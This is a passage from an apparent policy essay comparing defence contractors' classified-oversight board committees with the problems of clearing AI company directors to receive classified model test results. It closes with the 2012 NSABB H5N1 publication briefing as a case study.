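| | Lockheed Martin | Boeing | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearances | Every member | Every member | Where necessary or desirable |
| Independence from management | Every member | At least two members, in practice all four | The chair |
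| Meetings | At least two a year | As needed, three in 2025 | As needed |
| Reports to the full board | Every action, within the limits of classification | Topics and actions, with classified information protected | Regular reports on activities |

In all three, the weak point is how much the committee can tell the other directors. Lockheed Martin's committee reports its actions at the next board meeting, but only as far as their classification allows. The full board can then revise or reverse most of those actions, but this power is of little use if the other directors know only that the committee has approved "a programme", and not what it does or what might go wrong with it. In practice, they can judge whether the committee worked carefully, and perhaps how much money is at stake, but must leave the rest to the committee.

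Even directors with clearances may not see all the classified work their committee oversees, because some programmes are open only to a short list of people, whatever clearance others hold. Under its committee charter, Lockheed Martin undertakes to ask the government for such access when the committee needs it, but members have no duty to maintain it continuously. Cubic's charter also recognises that government restrictions may prevent members from seeing information about certain programmes.

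### Do the committees work?

There is very little public evidence of how well these committees perform. They evaluate themselves every year, but the companies do not publish the results, and outsiders cannot compare a committee's judgement with what happened on a programme because the programmes are classified.

Boeing says that in 2025 its committee reviewed bids, the finances and operations of classified programmes, progress on safety and quality, problems with suppliers, and security procedures. This account does not show that the committee changed a decision or caught something management had missed. The committee met three times that year, less often than any of the company's other five committees, while the aerospace safety committee met 16 times. Three long meetings could be enough, and three of the four members also sit on the safety committee, so they come to safety questions prepared.

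A cleared committee is still likely to do better than an uncleared board, because its members can ask for the underlying documents, question the engineers and compare management's account with an auditor's or an inspector's. Anyone on the board can also use the company's financial results as a measure of success. If a secret aircraft costs far more than planned, the loss eventually appears in those results, even if the reason stays classified. An AI company's board has no comparable figure for catastrophic risk, because a model that could help someone build a weapon may earn as much as a harmless one until somebody uses it for that purpose.

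### An AI company without a classified contract for the test

AI companies could appoint a committee like Lockheed Martin's, but they would have trouble getting it the classified information it needs.

The contractor system is based on a company's need for classified information to carry out a contract or agreement. An agency can test a model without creating that need, because the developer can supply the model without seeing the answers to the questions government staff ask it. Similarly, under the subcontracting provisions of the Code of Federal Regulations, a contract that requires no access to classified information does not count as a classified contract.

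A developer may have a facility clearance for another reason, such as supplying a model to the Pentagon, but that doesn't entitle its directors to see a classified test result. When one contractor visits another to discuss classified matters, for example, the person who will disclose the information decides whether the visitor needs it, generally based on a contract between the two companies. Without a contract, the visitor must genuinely need the information to serve an agency's purpose. If officials applied the same reasoning to a board, a committee cleared to oversee military sales could see the terms of those sales but be refused the NNSA's findings on the same model.

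An agency could remove this obstacle in its testing agreement. If the agreement provided for the company to receive classified findings so that it could repair its safeguards, the company would need access to do its part of the work. The agreement could also name two or three directors as recipients because they decide whether to release the model. Code of Federal Regulations section 117.9 allows a limited clearance for "a single, narrowly defined contract, agreement, or circumstance". The agency has to describe a compelling need, explain why the clearance should be limited and formally accept the risk. Access ends when it is no longer needed. No AI company is publicly known to have such an arrangement for its overseers.

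Even with security clearances, an Anthropic committee would be in a weaker position than its counterparts in the defence industry. Lockheed Martin's directors review their own company's work. The company wrote the bid, employs the engineers and holds the test data, so management can usually produce whatever the directors ask for. In the tests of Claude, government staff wrote the nuclear questions and marked the answers. An Anthropic committee could read whatever the NNSA sent and question the company's engineers about the model, but those engineers did not run the tests.

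AI development is also faster. A military aircraft takes years to develop, so a committee that meets two or three times a year can follow it. An AI developer may release several models in that time, and under the cyber order the government has at most 30 days before the release to trusted partners. The committee would have to meet at short notice in an approved place. The meeting might work like a classified conference or similar gathering. Under the rules for those, the agency approves everyone who attends, speakers present orally or on a screen, nobody receives copies, and any classified notes have to stay in secure storage. A director might have to vote a week later largely from memory.

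A company's structure could also limit its overseers' access. Under another part of the Code of Federal Regulations, when a subsidiary does all the classified work, the government may exclude the parent organisation from access instead of clearing it. This suits a holding company with no interest in the details. At OpenAI, however, the committee that can halt a release belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. If officials treated the Foundation as a parent and excluded it, the committee would sit in the organisation without access. OpenAI could avoid this by asking the government to clear the committee's members for a role in the commercial company, and it would be wise to ask before the first classified warning arrives.

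### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

One example of outside overseers receiving a classified briefing comes from biology. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) is a panel of scientists, lawyers and public health experts that advises the US government on research that others could misuse. In the autumn of 2011, the government asked it to review two unpublished papers on H5N1 influenza, both based on studies funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

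H5N1 mainly infects birds, but it had killed nearly 60 per cent of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections since 2003. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier's in the Netherlands had each produced a virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human flu. Publishing the work might help other scientists recognise dangerous mutations in nature and prepare for them, but it might also give a terrorist or a hostile state instructions for starting a pandemic.

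Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, described the first votes to senators in April 2012 (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Biological Security*, 2012). In November 2011, the members unanimously recommended against publishing the papers. They then recommended, by a split vote, that only redacted versions without the key elements be generally available. Michael Osterholm, a board member who directs an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) that the recommendations had taken hundreds of hours of conference calls and were unanimous. In Keim's more precise account, only the first was unanimous.

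The board met again, this time in person, on 29 and 30 March 2012. According to NSABB (2012), it was to consider revised manuscripts, new non-public epidemiological information, and security information from a classified briefing. Members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. (CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012) mistakenly gives the second vote as "18 to six", but only 18 members voted.) Keim said the votes differed because Kawaoka had started with a less dangerous flu virus, whereas Fouchier had directly altered naturally occurring H5N1. NIH accepted the board's advice in April, as CIDRAP's *Biosecurity issues* reported.

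### How much the briefing mattered

The briefers came from the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterterrorism Center. Keim could not describe the details, but he testified that many members came away with the impression that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse, and that refusing to publish would probably have undesirable political consequences. Countries were cooperating on flu under fragile agreements, and intelligence officials thought that withholding the papers could damage those agreements.

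Keim believed that the briefing greatly affected the members' deliberations and the outcome. If it moved only three members from opposing Fouchier's paper to supporting it, the vote without the briefing would have been 9 to 9.

But other things had changed since November, so the reversal does not measure the effect of the briefing alone. According to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, officials had decided that restricting the full papers to vetted experts would be too difficult. The members therefore had to choose between full publication and none, and some who still preferred redaction may have voted for publication as the lesser evil. The government had also just issued a new policy for overseeing this kind of research.

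The members also had new scientific information. Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH funds infectious disease research, told the senators that many people had wrongly believed that the ferrets infected through the air had died. Thomas Inglesby, the director of a biosecurity centre, was not reassured. He pointed out that Fouchier's virus still killed ferrets when researchers put it directly into their windpipes, as the natural virus did. An informed person could therefore oppose publication on the public evidence without disputing anything in the briefing.

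### Access without the evidence

The hearing record does not state which members held security clearances, or at what level. The briefing was classified Secret, so those present should have had at least temporary approval for that level. They learned only afterwards that the information supporting the briefers' conclusions was classified higher. Keim said they "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith". They could not examine the data or the assumptions, and he thought the board was perhaps a little naive in that setting.

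Osterholm was much harsher. In a letter to NIH on 12 April, which was leaked to the press, he wrote that the meeting "was designed to produce the outcome that occurred". As CityNews quotes it, his best-known complaint, that the members had heard a "one-sided" picture, was about the general account of the risks and benefits of publication rather than the classified briefing. He called the briefing "incomplete and, dare I say, useless". According to CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*, he complained that the briefers had left out the risk that rogue or irresponsible scientists would try to repeat the experiments. He also objected that the board had not heard from anyone who tracked and controlled H5N1 in the field and could have tested the claim that publication would help surveillance.

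The Scientist's *Flu Review Criticized* reports that Osterholm had voted to publish one of the papers, so he was not simply a defeated opponent of publication. He had also worked on biosecurity for the health department for 20 years, which gave him some basis for comparing this briefing with others.

Fauci disagreed. He told the senators that he had a great deal of trust in the Director of National Intelligence to tell the government what it needed to know. He added that the organisers had not left out any witness Osterholm proposed. This is a fair reply to the complaint about the agenda, but not to the one about the briefing, because the members could hardly have asked for intelligence they did not know existed. Trust in the director's honesty also does not show that the briefers covered the right question. An accurate assessment of terrorists and hostile states could still leave out a careless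 scientist with a poorly equipped laboratory.

Keim accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that the list of witnesses was biased because the main speakers were the researchers who wanted their work published. But he thought the members had coped with this well. They were experienced scientists, they had the manuscripts in front of them, and they questioned Fouchier for more than two hours. They had neither the documents nor the expertise to check the intelligence in the same way, so they could not correct for an incomplete briefing.

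This part of the case also applies to an AI company. A clearance would let a director hear that an agency had found a model safe, and perhaps some of the reasons, but the director would still depend on the officials who chose what to put in the briefing. An agency that wanted to use the model, or to delay it, could influence the decision without saying anything false, and an honest briefer could do the same by accident. The comparison is limited because the NSABB existed to advise the government, which therefore had an obvious reason to brief its members. Company directors would first have to establish that they needed the information.

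Keim thought that summary briefings of this kind might be unavoidable, and that every advisory board would to some extent have to take one at face value. A cleared committee could reduce its dependence on the briefers. It could ask in advance how highly the supporting evidence was classified, and request that the agency clear one technically qualified member to read it. That member could then tell the others whether the summary was fair and whether it left out a serious risk, without repeating the evidence. The committee could also ask to hear from an analyst who disagreed with the conclusion. If the agency refused both requests, the members would know before voting that nobody on their side had checked the briefing.
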